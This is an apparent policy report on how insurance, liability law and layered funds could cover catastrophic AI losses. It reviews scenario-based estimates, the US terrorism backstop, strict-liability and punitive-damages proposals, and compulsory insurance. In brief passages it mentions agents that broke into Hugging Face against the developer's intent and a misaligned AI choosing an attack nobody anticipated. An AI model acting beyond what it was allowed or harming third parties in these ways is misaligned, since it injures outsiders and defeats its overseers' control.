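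In this process, an agency writes a scenario and gives it to a group of underwriters. The underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost on average. The agency combines these figures with estimates for disasters that have already happened, publishes the result and then writes another scenario.

The mathematics is similar to what insurers use for hurricanes. The number of disasters in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a constant average rate. The size of each loss is also random. If a disaster happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ on average, its expected yearly loss is λ × ξ, and the expected losses of different disasters can simply be added. (The paper's full model, called a Lévy process, also includes small everyday changes in risk, which the exercise ignores.)

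Here is an example with two invented scenarios. To keep it simple, each disaster always costs the same amount.

| Scenario | Average frequency (λ) | Loss (ξ) | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fault disables a cloud provider | Once in 50 years | $10 billion | $200 million |
| Engineered epidemic | Once in 1,000 years | $500 billion | $500 million |
| Both | | | $700 million |

The result is a distribution of yearly losses as well as an average. There is a 97.9% chance that neither disaster happens in a given year, about a 2% chance of a $10 billion loss and about a 0.1% chance of a $500 billion loss. The standard deviation is about $16 billion, or 23 times the average.

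Carpenter and colleagues compare this estimate with that of an analyst who doesn't write scenarios and identifies only part of the imagined risk. An analyst who identified a quarter of it would estimate $175 million instead of $700 million.

The paper recommends keeping the people who write scenarios separate from those who estimate the probabilities. Writers try to make a disaster vivid and coherent, which can make it seem likelier than it is. Suppose a writer invents a $10 trillion disaster and thinks it could happen once in 1,000 years. It would add $10 billion a year to the expected loss and outweigh everything else in the table. A skeptical underwriter who put it at once in a million years would add only $10 million a year. The separation also helps because underwriters who wrote their own scenarios might avoid disasters that would embarrass their employers.

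### Are the numbers too precise?

Critics can fairly object that multiplying two guesses gives another guess, even if the result looks like a measurement. If the true frequency of the epidemic in the table were anywhere from once in 100 years to once in 10,000 years, the combined expected loss would be anywhere from $5.2 billion down to $250 million. Reporting only $700 million would hide nearly all of that uncertainty.

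The paper accepts that an imagined disaster offers "no reality check". It treats the errors in underwriters' loss estimates as random and averaging zero, so they widen the distribution without shifting its center. But underwriters could easily all be wrong in the same direction, as insurers were before September 11. Collecting hundreds of estimates would not correct this if many insurers used the same software. Carpenter and co-authors (2026) report that Moody's is already developing a commercial tool for estimating losses in the terrorism exercise.

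The mathematical case for writing scenarios is also weaker than it looks, because the paper measures the other analyst's error against the estimate from the scenarios, not against the true risk. An analyst who ignores some of the scenarios will therefore always appear to underestimate the risk, even if the scenarios greatly exaggerate it. The paper discusses exaggeration separately and concludes that independent underwriting would reduce it only if the underwriters' judgment were good enough.

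Other assumptions could make the estimate too low. The basic model treats each event as independent, but real disasters can cluster, for example when several groups exploit a newly discovered flaw. The paper adds that malicious people could learn from published scenarios, and that a misaligned AI system might choose a kind of attack nobody had written about. It suggests keeping some scenarios secret, although fewer experts could then check them.

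Insurers that don't make a rough estimate of a risk often implicitly treat it as zero. Insurers that included terrorism cover at no charge before 2001 were in effect doing this, and insurers with silent AI cover are doing it now. An insurer can check its estimate of the size of a loss against its own contracts and customer lists, so even a rough figure is worth collecting. Estimates of frequency have much less support, so an agency should publish them as wide ranges and explain why underwriters disagree.

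Attacks are still not easy to predict after ten years of terrorism loss exercises. American reinsurers told the government in 2026 that terrorism models had improved, but without "transformational changes" in the last few years.

### Does the backstop make insurers careless?

Free federal reinsurance could weaken insurers' incentive to price terrorism risk carefully. An insurer that takes on too much risk in Manhattan can pass 80% of its losses above the deductible to the government, which recovers the money through a surcharge on policyholders everywhere, not just that insurer's customers. The government may vary the surcharge by region and type of policy.

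Some evidence fits this concern. According to the Congressional Research Service, insurers typically provide 30% to 35% of terrorism cover without a specific charge, much as they did before 2001. It also reports little apparent success in developing a long-term private replacement, the program's original purpose. Private reinsurers have more capacity than they used to, but Insurance Business' *The hidden coverage gaps behind America’s terrorism backstop* reports that the commercial market still relies on the government for the largest losses.

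The clearest warning for AI is that captives would receive 46% of the federal money in the Ashburn scenario, though they earn only 5% of the premiums in the program's lines. The government would pay 48% of the captives' losses, compared with about 26% for large ordinary insurers. A captive's premiums can be small compared with the loss from a single attack, and smaller premiums mean a smaller deductible. A captive owned by an AI developer might gain in the same way if terrorists attacked the developer's data centers.

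Evidence also suggests that the program leaves insurers with plenty to lose. Since 2015 Congress has doubled the loss needed to trigger payments and cut the federal share from 85% to 80%, yet terrorism cover has remained widely available and affordable. The U.S. Treasury found nothing in the program that discouraged private cover, but it runs the program, and most commenters were insurers, brokers or businesses that benefit from it.

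This evidence can't show how insurers would behave without the backstop. The program lapsed for 12 days in January 2015, but many policies last a year and insurers could expect Congress to renew it. No attack has been certified under the program, so whether insurers charged enough is also untested.

Moral hazard would probably be a bigger problem in a backstop for AI developers than in the terrorism program. A developer decides how to test its models, who can use them and which safeguards to run, while the owner of an office tower can hire guards but has little influence over whether terrorists attack the city. Trout warns that a badly designed government backstop for catastrophic risks could create severe moral hazard. If Congress copied the terrorism program for AI without adding a charge that varied with each developer's safety, other insured businesses, such as a bakery, would help pay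 for a careless developer's accident.

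## Liability rules proposed for AI disasters

A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, so if courts decide that the attacker alone is responsible for an AI-aided attack, the developer's insurer pays the victims nothing. If such rulings are expected, developers have little reason to buy cover and insurers have little reason to inspect developers' work. Unclear law also makes cover harder to price, because the insurer has to estimate how judges and juries will decide as well as the chance of a disaster.

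Congress has not passed a liability law for AI disasters, so liability depends mainly on state tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful harm.

### What victims must prove today

Most victims would begin with a negligence claim. They would have to show that the developer had a duty to take reasonable care and breached it, that the breach caused their harm, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey concluded in a 2024 primer for the research organization RAND that careless developers already face substantial liability under these rules, but that it is very uncertain how courts will apply them to AI.

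Under negligence law, courts often decide whether a defendant was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000 prevents an expected $10 million of harm a year. A developer would be careless to leave it out if it cost $5 million a year, but not if it cost $20 million, and in the second case the developer would owe nothing if the disaster happened. Victims therefore bear whatever risk remains after reasonable precautions.

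Causation is hardest to prove when a criminal causes the harm. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, the building's owner sued the makers of the fertilizer in the bomb, arguing that they could have made it harder to detonate. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1999. It held that the makers had no duty to prevent the crime and that the bombers' acts broke the chain of causation. But in 2003 a federal judge in New York allowed victims of the September 11 attacks to sue Boeing over its cockpit doors, because a hijacker breaking into the cockpit was a danger the company should have foreseen.

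An AI developer would compare its model to the fertilizer, and victims would compare the model's safeguards to the cockpit doors. Victims might have the better argument if the developer had tested whether its model could help with weapons and published the results, because it would then struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. The test results an insurer uses to set its price could therefore also help victims win their lawsuits.

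Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Victims must still prove the rest of their case. California's suit against OpenAI may show what courts expect of a careful developer.

Even when a business proves that a stranger's carelessness reduced its income, courts generally do not let it recover that income unless it also suffered an injury or property damage. A leak that began in 2015 at a gas storage site near Los Angeles lasted almost four months and drove thousands of people from their homes. Local businesses lost customers, but California's highest court ruled in 2019 that they could not recover the lost income from the gas company. Under the same rule, most of the $243 billion of lost output in the mildest blackout that Lloyd's modeled would never become a liability claim.

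This rule makes a developer's liability easier to insure by removing its largest and least predictable part. But the businesses or their own insurers then have to bear those losses.

### Is a model a product?

Product liability law could spare victims having to prove carelessness, because a manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product injures someone. But many states judge a design defect by asking whether a reasonable alternative design existed, which is close to a test of carelessness.

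UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that it is still unresolved whether AI is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

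A Democratic and a Republican senator introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. The bill would create a federal right to sue AI developers under product liability law. Victims could sue over a defective design, a missing warning or a broken promise about the system, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, has drafted a model state bill with a similar aim. It would make frontier developers the legal manufacturers of their models unless someone else had substantially altered the models.

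Insurers have decades of experience with product claims, so these bills would remove one source of doubt for them. But insurers would still have to guess what counts as a defect in a model that behaves differently each time someone uses it.

### Europe's choice

The European Union has already classified software, including AI, as a product in its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. Victims do not have to prove carelessness. If a system is so complex that proving a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, would be excessively difficult, a court can presume either one once the victim shows it is likely. The developer can then try to disprove it.

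The directive also prevents a developer from reducing its liability on the grounds that a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. Victims must still prove that the product was defective, so a developer would not automatically be liable when a criminal used its model.

The new directive no longer lets countries cap liability for injuries from identical products with the same defect, so insurers lose a useful limit. Under the old directive, Germany set its cap at €85 million. If a faulty medical model injured 10,000 Germans and each was owed €50,000, the total would be €500 million, and the developer would have owed only 17% of that under the old cap.

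However, it covers only individuals, and only for injury, property damage and the loss of personal data. A factory that loses a month's income because of a faulty model has no claim under it.

A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made some fault-based claims easier by letting courts order developers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business that wants to sue a careless developer therefore depends on the applicable national law, and an insurer covering the whole EU has to consider 27 sets of national rules.

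### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm its model caused even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. American courts already apply this rule to activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous no matter how carefully people do them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that courts should treat frontier AI like "housing wild animals or blasting dynamite". A court might hesitate because the rule usually applies to uncommon activities, and using AI has become very common. Weil could answer that training a frontier model is still rare. Alternatively, as he suggests in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a state legislature could require its courts to apply strict liability to certain AI harms.

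The Future of Life Institute has drafted a bill that would do this. As Tsalidis (2026), in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, sets out, a frontier developer would be strictly liable if its models caused any of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

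The bill would count deaths, injuries and property damage over any 12 months, so many small accidents could together count as a catastrophe. This would create a sharp threshold for insurers. Suppose a developer's medical agents contribute to 99 deaths in a year, with damages of $10 million each, and courts find the developer careless in ten cases. The developer owes $100 million. One more death could make it strictly liable for all 100, raising the total to $1 billion. That one death would cost the insurer an extra $900 million, if the policy's limit were high enough.

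The bill would apply to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a number that the draft leaves open to change. It would not cover a company that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power.

Several developers may contribute to one model, for example when one company adapts another's. Victims could collect the full amount from any frontier developer among them, which would then have to seek contributions from the others. This helps victims when one developer is bankrupt, but an insurer covering a careful developer could end up paying the bankrupt one's share. A developer that released a model for anyone to download would be liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe caused by the model or others derived from it. An insurer could not inspect those derived models or know how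 many there were.

The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to limit the damages they owe under it or to make customers pay those damages. Hospitals, cloud providers and other businesses that use or host the models would have no liability under the bill, though people could still sue them under other laws.

Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide what a careful developer would have done, which is hard for an underwriter to predict in a field with few settled standards. Two large uncertainties would remain. Victims of a weapons attack would still have to prove that the model caused their harm. The bill also counts a disruption of infrastructure as a catastrophe even if nobody is hurt, but it does not specify whether every business that lost income could claim. In the Lloyd's blackout scenario, this could change the compensation owed by hundreds of billions of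 dollars. The bill does not cap damages or require developers to buy insurance, so victims might not be paid in full if the developer lacks the money.

### The SAFE AI Act and other federal drafts

The draft SAFE AI Act, sponsored by two Democratic representatives and one Republican, would make developers liable under federal law for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties", according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. This rule seems to fit the break-in at Hugging Face closely, since the agents acted against a company that was not OpenAI's customer, in a way OpenAI had not intended. It fits a weapons attack less well. If a model helped a terrorist who asked for help, it would have done what its user intended, and a court would have to decide whether "unintended" refers to the developer's intentions or the user's.

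The sponsors published an outline on November 19, 2026, and the draft followed in early December. One sponsor called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), so stronger state laws would remain in force. Insurers might therefore have to price a federal rule and several state rules for the same disaster. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

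Another draft, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by AI agents. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in October (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Republicans are divided. A discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), but a federal policy framework described by The Fulcrum would not hold developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools.

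That choice matters more to insurers than most of the details. If Congress adopted the framework's position, a developer would need almost no liability insurance against AI-aided weapons attacks, and its insurer would have no financial reason to care how well the developer blocked dangerous requests.

### A cap and a single responsible party

In 2024 Trout proposed a special liability rule for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the weapon involved or the infrastructure affected. A frontier developer's liability for them would be strict, capped and exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer.

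Trout would hold the developer responsible because it can usually prevent accidents most cheaply. According to the research he reviews, the operator has less influence on safety as a system becomes more autonomous, or as the developer learns much more about it than the operator knows. The developer would keep a few defenses, for instance if the victim wrongfully caused the accident.

Exclusive liability would help insurers the way channeling does for reactors, and would lead to fewer lawsuits over how to divide the blame. But a power company that put an untested agent in charge of its control room would owe nothing to people harmed by the resulting blackout, so its insurer would have no reason to ask how the company used AI.

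Trout's first argument for the cap is that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay. If the cap is well above that amount and the developer has to carry insurance, victims should receive more than they would under unlimited liability. This is persuasive only if insurers sell the coverage. A $500 million policy would pay 0.25% of a $200 billion liability.

Trout also argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. That would be true only if the law required developers to insure their whole liability, since insurers can otherwise set their own limits. Third, he argues that raising liability far above about $200 billion would likely make developers do less without making them more careful, but he offers no data for the figure.

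Another reason to set a cap in advance is that legislators might limit a developer's liability after a disaster anyway. Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress limited the airlines' liability to the amount of their insurance. A cap set beforehand could at least come with conditions, such as a duty to insure.

Trout's rule would also need an official to decide what counts as a Critical AI Occurrence. Nuclear regulators can measure how much radiation escaped, but no instrument can measure how close a group of AI agents came to causing a catastrophe. Until courts or a regulator had decided some cases, an insurer would not know whether an incident like the Hugging Face break-in would count.

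### Making rivals pay the shortfall

Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed in 2025 that frontier developers share what he calls residual liability. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the others would owe the rest.

Suppose one of five developers causes $300 billion of harm and can pay only $100 billion. If the other four shared the shortfall equally, each would owe $50 billion. The nuclear scheme, by contrast, caps each operator's share at a fixed amount.

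Friedman's rule would let victims draw on the whole industry's money, which addresses the problem of developers that can't pay the damages they owe. It would also give rival developers a reason to watch one another, and their engineers probably understand the dangers better than an insurer's do. But developers guard their methods closely, and competition law might restrict what they could agree on.

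A poor developer could impose huge costs on rich ones. If a start-up with $1 billion caused the same $300 billion of harm, each of the four others would owe almost $75 billion. They would have good reason to press the start-up to be careful, but also a reason to drive it out of business. The start-up would still lose at most its $1 billion.

The rule would make accumulation worse for insurers. An insurer that sold each of the five developers a separate $500 million policy would normally expect to pay $500 million for a disaster at one of them. If the policies also covered shared liability, the same disaster could cost it $2.5 billion. Insurers would probably exclude the shared part or offer lower limits. Trout lists Friedman's idea among several market-based approaches that he thinks duplicate what the insurance industry already does. His criticism is less convincing for losses larger than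 insurers will cover.

### Charging a catastrophe to a smaller accident

None of these rules could deter a developer with the threat of damages it could never pay. To solve this, Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages, which courts add to ordinary compensation. The developer would pay them after a smaller accident related to the larger danger, while it still had money and there were still courts to collect it.

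Weil explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that the aim of these damages is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. For example, a system might have a 1-in-100 chance of causing $100 million of harm and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe that nobody could compensate. The expected harm is $1 million from the first risk and $10 million from the second.

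| | Chance | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller accident | 1 in 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | $1 trillion | $10 million |

With ordinary damages, the developer expects to pay $1 million, although its system creates $11 million of expected harm. The smaller accident has a 1-in-100 chance of happening, so to make up the $10 million difference, the court must add 100 times that amount, or $1 billion, to the $100 million in ordinary damages. The developer would then owe $1.1 billion after the accident. One percent of that is $11 million, which matches the expected harm.

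The rule gives developers a reason to spend money on preventing catastrophes without requiring anyone to hold $1 trillion. Its main weakness, which Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, is that a developer could prevent the warning without preventing the catastrophe.

For example, a $5 million filter might halve the chance of the smaller accident and have no effect on the chance of the catastrophe. If the punitive damages stayed at $1 billion, the filter would cut the developer's expected payments from $11 million to $5.5 million, so it would be a good investment. But the expected harm would fall by only $500,000. A court could correct this by doubling the punitive damages to $2 billion, because the accident was now half as likely. The developer would then expect to pay $10.5 million with the filter, only $500,000 less than without it. But the court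 would have to know that the filter did not reduce the risk of the catastrophe.

Weil proposes higher punitive damages for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. This makes sense, but courts would have to judge how a safety measure affects the likelihood of an event that has never happened.

Weil notes in an article for the Institute for Law & AI that the rule also does little about disasters that give no warning. If the 1-in-100 chance applies each year, a developer has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a smaller accident. A young company racing its rivals might reasonably ignore a penalty it will probably never face. Weil also points out that liability cannot make a leading lab pay for pushing its competitors to take more risks.

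### Would courts award the $1 billion?

Punitive damages normally punish bad behavior. California, for instance, requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Weil's rule would have to cover accidents that involve none of these, so legislatures or courts would first have to change the law.

The US Constitution also limits the size of the awards. In a 2003 case against the insurer State Farm, the Supreme Court ruled that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. It said that when the compensation is already large, the limit might be as low as an award equal to the compensation. The $1 billion award in the example is ten times the $100 million of compensation. If a court cut the award to nine times the compensation, the developer's expected payment would fall from $11 million to $10 million. If the court allowed only an award equal to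 the compensation, the expected payment would fall to $2 million.

The limit is a much greater obstacle when the smaller accident does little damage, as many near misses do. If it caused $1 million of harm instead of $100 million, the rule would still require $1 billion in punitive damages, a thousand times the compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be $9 million, less than 1% of what the rule requires.

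A 2007 Supreme Court decision in a smoker's case against Philip Morris may be harder to overcome. The Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit. Nearly all the potential victims of a $1 trillion catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit. Jurors may still consider the danger to others when they judge how badly the company behaved, and the punitive award in that case, nearly 100 times the compensation, eventually stood. A legislature might also avoid some of these limits by making companies pay the state a separate charge for dangerous near misses, although courts would review that too.

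Another difficulty is that California and New York do not let insurers pay punitive damages, because that would weaken the punishment. Delaware allows it. Under California's rule, the developer in the example would pay the $1 billion in punitive damages itself, and its insurer would pay only the $100 million.

This prevents moral hazard, but it gives the insurer little financial stake in the catastrophe. The insurer's expected cost would be $1 million out of $11 million, so it would inspect the developer mainly for the risk of smaller accidents. Harvard College (2026) describes a talk in which Weil combined punitive damages with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. For the two to work together, states would have to allow insurers to cover the punitive damages, and insurers would have to offer limits above $1 billion.

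The table shows how strongly the award depends on the estimated odds. In every row the smaller accident causes $100 million of harm and the catastrophe $1 trillion.

| Chance of smaller accident | Chance of catastrophe | Punitive damages | Multiple of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | $100 million | 1 |
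| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $10 billion | 100 |

Experts for the two sides could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about either probability. Insurers and the government disagreed by nearly that much about reactors. The experts would also be estimating the chance of the smaller accident after it had happened, and people tend to think an event was more likely once they know it happened. That bias would favor the developer, because a higher estimate means lower punitive damages.

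Legal scholars disagree about how much to expect from courts. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think tort law should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers impose risks on others. Weil's calculation is a good guide to how large the penalty should be, but courts applying it under current American law would probably award far less after most near misses, and often nothing.

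### Safe harbors for certified systems

Other proposals would reduce a developer's liability in return for an outside safety check. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organizations to certify AI systems. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, its developer could have used the certificate as a defense in court. Ohio's HB 628 would also create a safe harbor for certified systems.

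Certification could reduce the information asymmetry that insurers complain about. An underwriter that cannot afford to test a frontier model could rely on a specialist's inspection and require the developer to stay certified. For this reason, CSIS recommends standards for AI systems and government-licensed independent organizations to verify that systems meet them.

A certificate could replace insurance. One that protected the developer from all claims would leave it with no liability to insure, and victims of a certified system would receive nothing from the developer. Insurers of businesses harmed by the system could no longer recover their payments from the developer, so premiums for ordinary property and cyber policies might rise. A certifier paid by developers would also have a reason to be lenient, especially if developers could choose among several.

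The amount of protection the certificate gives the developer is therefore crucial. A law could treat the certificate as evidence that the developer took reasonable care, but let victims rebut it by showing that the developer had hidden a test result or changed the model after the inspection. The developer would still face some liability and need insurance. A certificate that expired with each major new model would also protect victims and insurers better than one that lasted for years.

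The RISE Act, a Republican bill in the US Senate, would protect AI developers from liability in exchange for disclosure instead of certification. PYMNTS reports that developers would publish their models' specifications, while doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals would remain responsible for the advice they give with AI. This might suit malpractice claims, where the victim can seek compensation from an insured professional. In a blackout or an epidemic there would usually be no such professional, and publishing specifications would not help the victims recover anything.

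CSIS suggests a federal scheme for AI similar to the SAFETY Act, a 2002 American law that creates a safe harbor while preserving insurance. The act protects companies that sell approved anti-terrorism technology, such as airport scanners. The Department of Homeland Security reviews the technology and sets how much liability insurance the seller must carry. If victims of a terrorist attack sue over the technology, the seller owes no more than that amount and no punitive damages.

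Under such a scheme, an insurer would know the most it could have to pay, and victims would know that money up to that limit existed. But the Act doesn't require sellers to buy more insurance than is available on reasonable terms. If regulators applied the same principle to frontier AI today, they might set the cap at around $500 million, and victims of a larger disaster would have no further claim against the developer.

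## Proposals to pay for AI disasters: compulsory insurance, a layered fund and catastrophe bonds

A liability rule can make a developer owe $50 billion, but victims receive only what someone can pay. Governments could require developers to buy insurance, or combine money from insurers, the AI industry and government in a layered fund. Developers could also sell catastrophe bonds to investors, who lose their investment if a disaster happens.

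### A narrow mandate with a high limit

According to CSIS, Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. In 2025, Trout set out what such a mandate should require and compared it with a version he thinks would achieve little.

| | The mandate Trout rejects | The mandate he proposes |
|---|---|---|
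| Who must buy insurance | Many developers, and businesses that use their models | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, many of them small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for CBRN weapons, infrastructure failures or harm from the widespread use of AI agents |
| Limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide the cover | Any insurer, including a developer's own captive | Insurers with a high financial rating, but no captive owned by one developer |

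Insurers would probably be willing to sell the broad, shallow cover. Trout expects several to compete for customers, keep prices down and wait for claims to show whether they had charged enough. That can work for a chatbot's wrong answers, which produce plenty of claims, but insurers can't learn how to price a disaster this way. If the law allowed them to exclude catastrophes, they almost certainly would. If it did not, an industry insider told Trout, insurers might at best set up a working group on the risk, and at worst assign it to someone who already had too much to do.

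A higher limit gives an insurer more reason to insist on safeguards. Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, saving society an expected $500 million a year. An insurer with a $100 million limit would save an expected $500,000 a year, hardly enough to pay for a few engineers. With a $2 billion limit, it would save $10 million, which could pay for a serious inspection program. Even then, its financial incentive to insist on the safeguard would be only one-fiftieth of society's.

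Research on pollution insurance offers some support for focusing insurance on catastrophes. In the studies Trout reviews, companies insured against small, frequent pollution sometimes became less careful, or improved only slightly. Insurance against large accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, appears to have reduced the harm. But storage tanks are far easier to inspect than AI models, and insurers knew what a sound tank looked like.

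### Who would sell a $2 billion policy?

Trout expects cover to run out not far above $500 million, so his mandate could leave developers unable to buy the insurance they needed to operate. He calls stopping AI development for this reason a "pyrrhic victory". He proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they don't. Such an association is a pool through which insurers jointly cover a risk they would otherwise avoid, and the government can force them to join if necessary.

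If 100 insurers shared a $2 billion policy equally, each could lose at most $20 million, so the insurance industry could afford the pool. But Trout expects the pool to charge higher premiums than a mutual and have worse relations with developers. A mutual would return any surplus to its members. It could also borrow engineers from them, as nuclear power's safety bodies do, which would ease the shortage of AI expertise among insurers.

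Five developers could start a mutual with $2 billion if each contributed $400 million. But if one method of misuse worked on all five companies' models, the mutual could face five claims of $2 billion in the same year. It might also struggle to buy reinsurance for an engineered epidemic, because reinsurers adopted disease exclusions after COVID-19.

The less money a developer has, the more the policy would help its victims. A start-up with $100 million could pay them 21 times as much with the $2 billion policy as without it, but the policy would add little to Anthropic's $131 billion of cash. For the largest developers, the argument for the mandate therefore depends mainly on whether insurers would make them more careful.

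A mutual would have mixed incentives to do so. Members would share the cost of each other's disasters, and no single developer would control the board, but the members would be setting their own safety standards. Trout points out that courts in negligence cases often compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. An insurer that covered the whole industry could so reduce claims by keeping its standards low. He prefers strict liability partly because the insurer would have to pay however low those standards were.

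Trout notes in his 2026 article that the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a US law from 1945, exempts much of the insurance business from federal antitrust rules, so competition law is less of an obstacle than it might seem. The exemption does not cover boycotts, so a mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit an AI company. It might have to accept a careless developer and rely on a higher premium or strict conditions to change the developer's behavior.

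### Did cyber insurance make anyone safer?

The best evidence against relying on insurers comes from cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that cyber insurance has done little to improve security in more than two decades.

Companies rarely had to report any cyberattack except a breach of personal data, so insurers did not know how often other attacks happened or what they cost. Insurers judged a customer's defenses using long questionnaires, which often missed important technical details, such as how the company had set up its encryption. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue and industry, and companies that spent more on security often paid no less for insurance.

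Insurers could have demanded better security as a condition of cover, but they had little evidence about which precautions worked. Their claims files often did not record what defenses a victim had. The lawyers insurers supplied after an attack sometimes discouraged investigators from writing this down, in case it helped someone sue. An insurer that insisted on a thorough inspection could also lose the customer to a less demanding competitor.

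Schwarcz and Wolff expect many AI risks to be harder still. There is little agreement on how to make AI systems safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing, and a victim may never find out that an attacker used AI. They would rather have governments require companies to report risks and incidents, which would give regulators and insurers information to learn from.

Their account also weakens Trout's evidence that insurers price cyber risk well. He treats the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 largely as a side effect of the pandemic. Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020 and say it led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums. If the surge began before COVID-19, the pandemic can't explain all of it.

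Trout (2026) replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, and they have agreed on some basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. He also argues that crude pricing is still useful, because premiums that rise with the size of a developer's business discourage it from expanding too fast, even if they don't reward it for taking care.

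That second argument is weak at the prices Trout reports. A $2 billion policy priced at 10% of its limit would cost $200 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $67 billion a year, so the premium would be about 0.3% of revenue. A developer racing its competitors is unlikely to slow down to save that much.

His first argument is better, because the narrow mandate would avoid some of the problems that Schwarcz and Wolff describe. A single compulsory insurer could not lose customers to a laxer one, and with $2 billion at stake in each of a few developers, it could afford to inspect them closely. It could also catch some failures even if it could not estimate the chance of a disaster. For example, it could have required OpenAI to run its monitoring software on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But the insurer would still not know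 which safeguards prevent a catastrophe, and having only a few large customers would not make that less of a problem.

Trout completed this research with funding from other organizations before he joined his current employer, the insurance start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). He and his critics agree that insurance won't make AI much safer unless governments also require developers to disclose more.

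### Three layers, and what they would pay

Trout's $2 billion policy would cover only 4% of a $50 billion disaster. In July 2026, AIUC and its co-authors outlined a larger structure in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could, with some strain, bear losses in the low tens of billions of dollars. They call a disaster costing more than about $50 billion "societal-scale" and consider it nearly uninsurable without government help.

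In their fund, private insurance would pay first, then a pool of money from the AI industry, and then the government. CSIS puts the private layer at roughly $500 million and the industry pool in the low tens of billions. Trout and colleagues describe the proportions in their diagram as illustrative. In the table, the pool is assumed to stop paying when the total loss reaches $20 billion, and the government pays everything above that.

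| Who pays | $50 billion loss | $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion (1%) | $0.5 billion (0.05%) |
| Industry pool | $19.5 billion (39%) | $19.5 billion (about 2%) |
| Government | $30 billion (60%) | $980 billion (98%) |

The government's share of the $1 trillion loss is nearly ten times the yearly cap on the US terrorism program. A pandemic could cost far more. Trout and colleagues put direct, health-related losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone. Insurers and the industry pool would together pay 0.2% of a loss that size.

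Five developers sharing the pool equally would owe $3.9 billion each, about as much as Anthropic's entire cash flow in the first half of 2026. They could pay after a disaster, as reactor operators would, but they might then have to pay just as customers were abandoning AI. They could instead pay in advance, at $390 million each a year for ten years. If a disaster came at the end of the third year, the pool would hold less than $6 billion.

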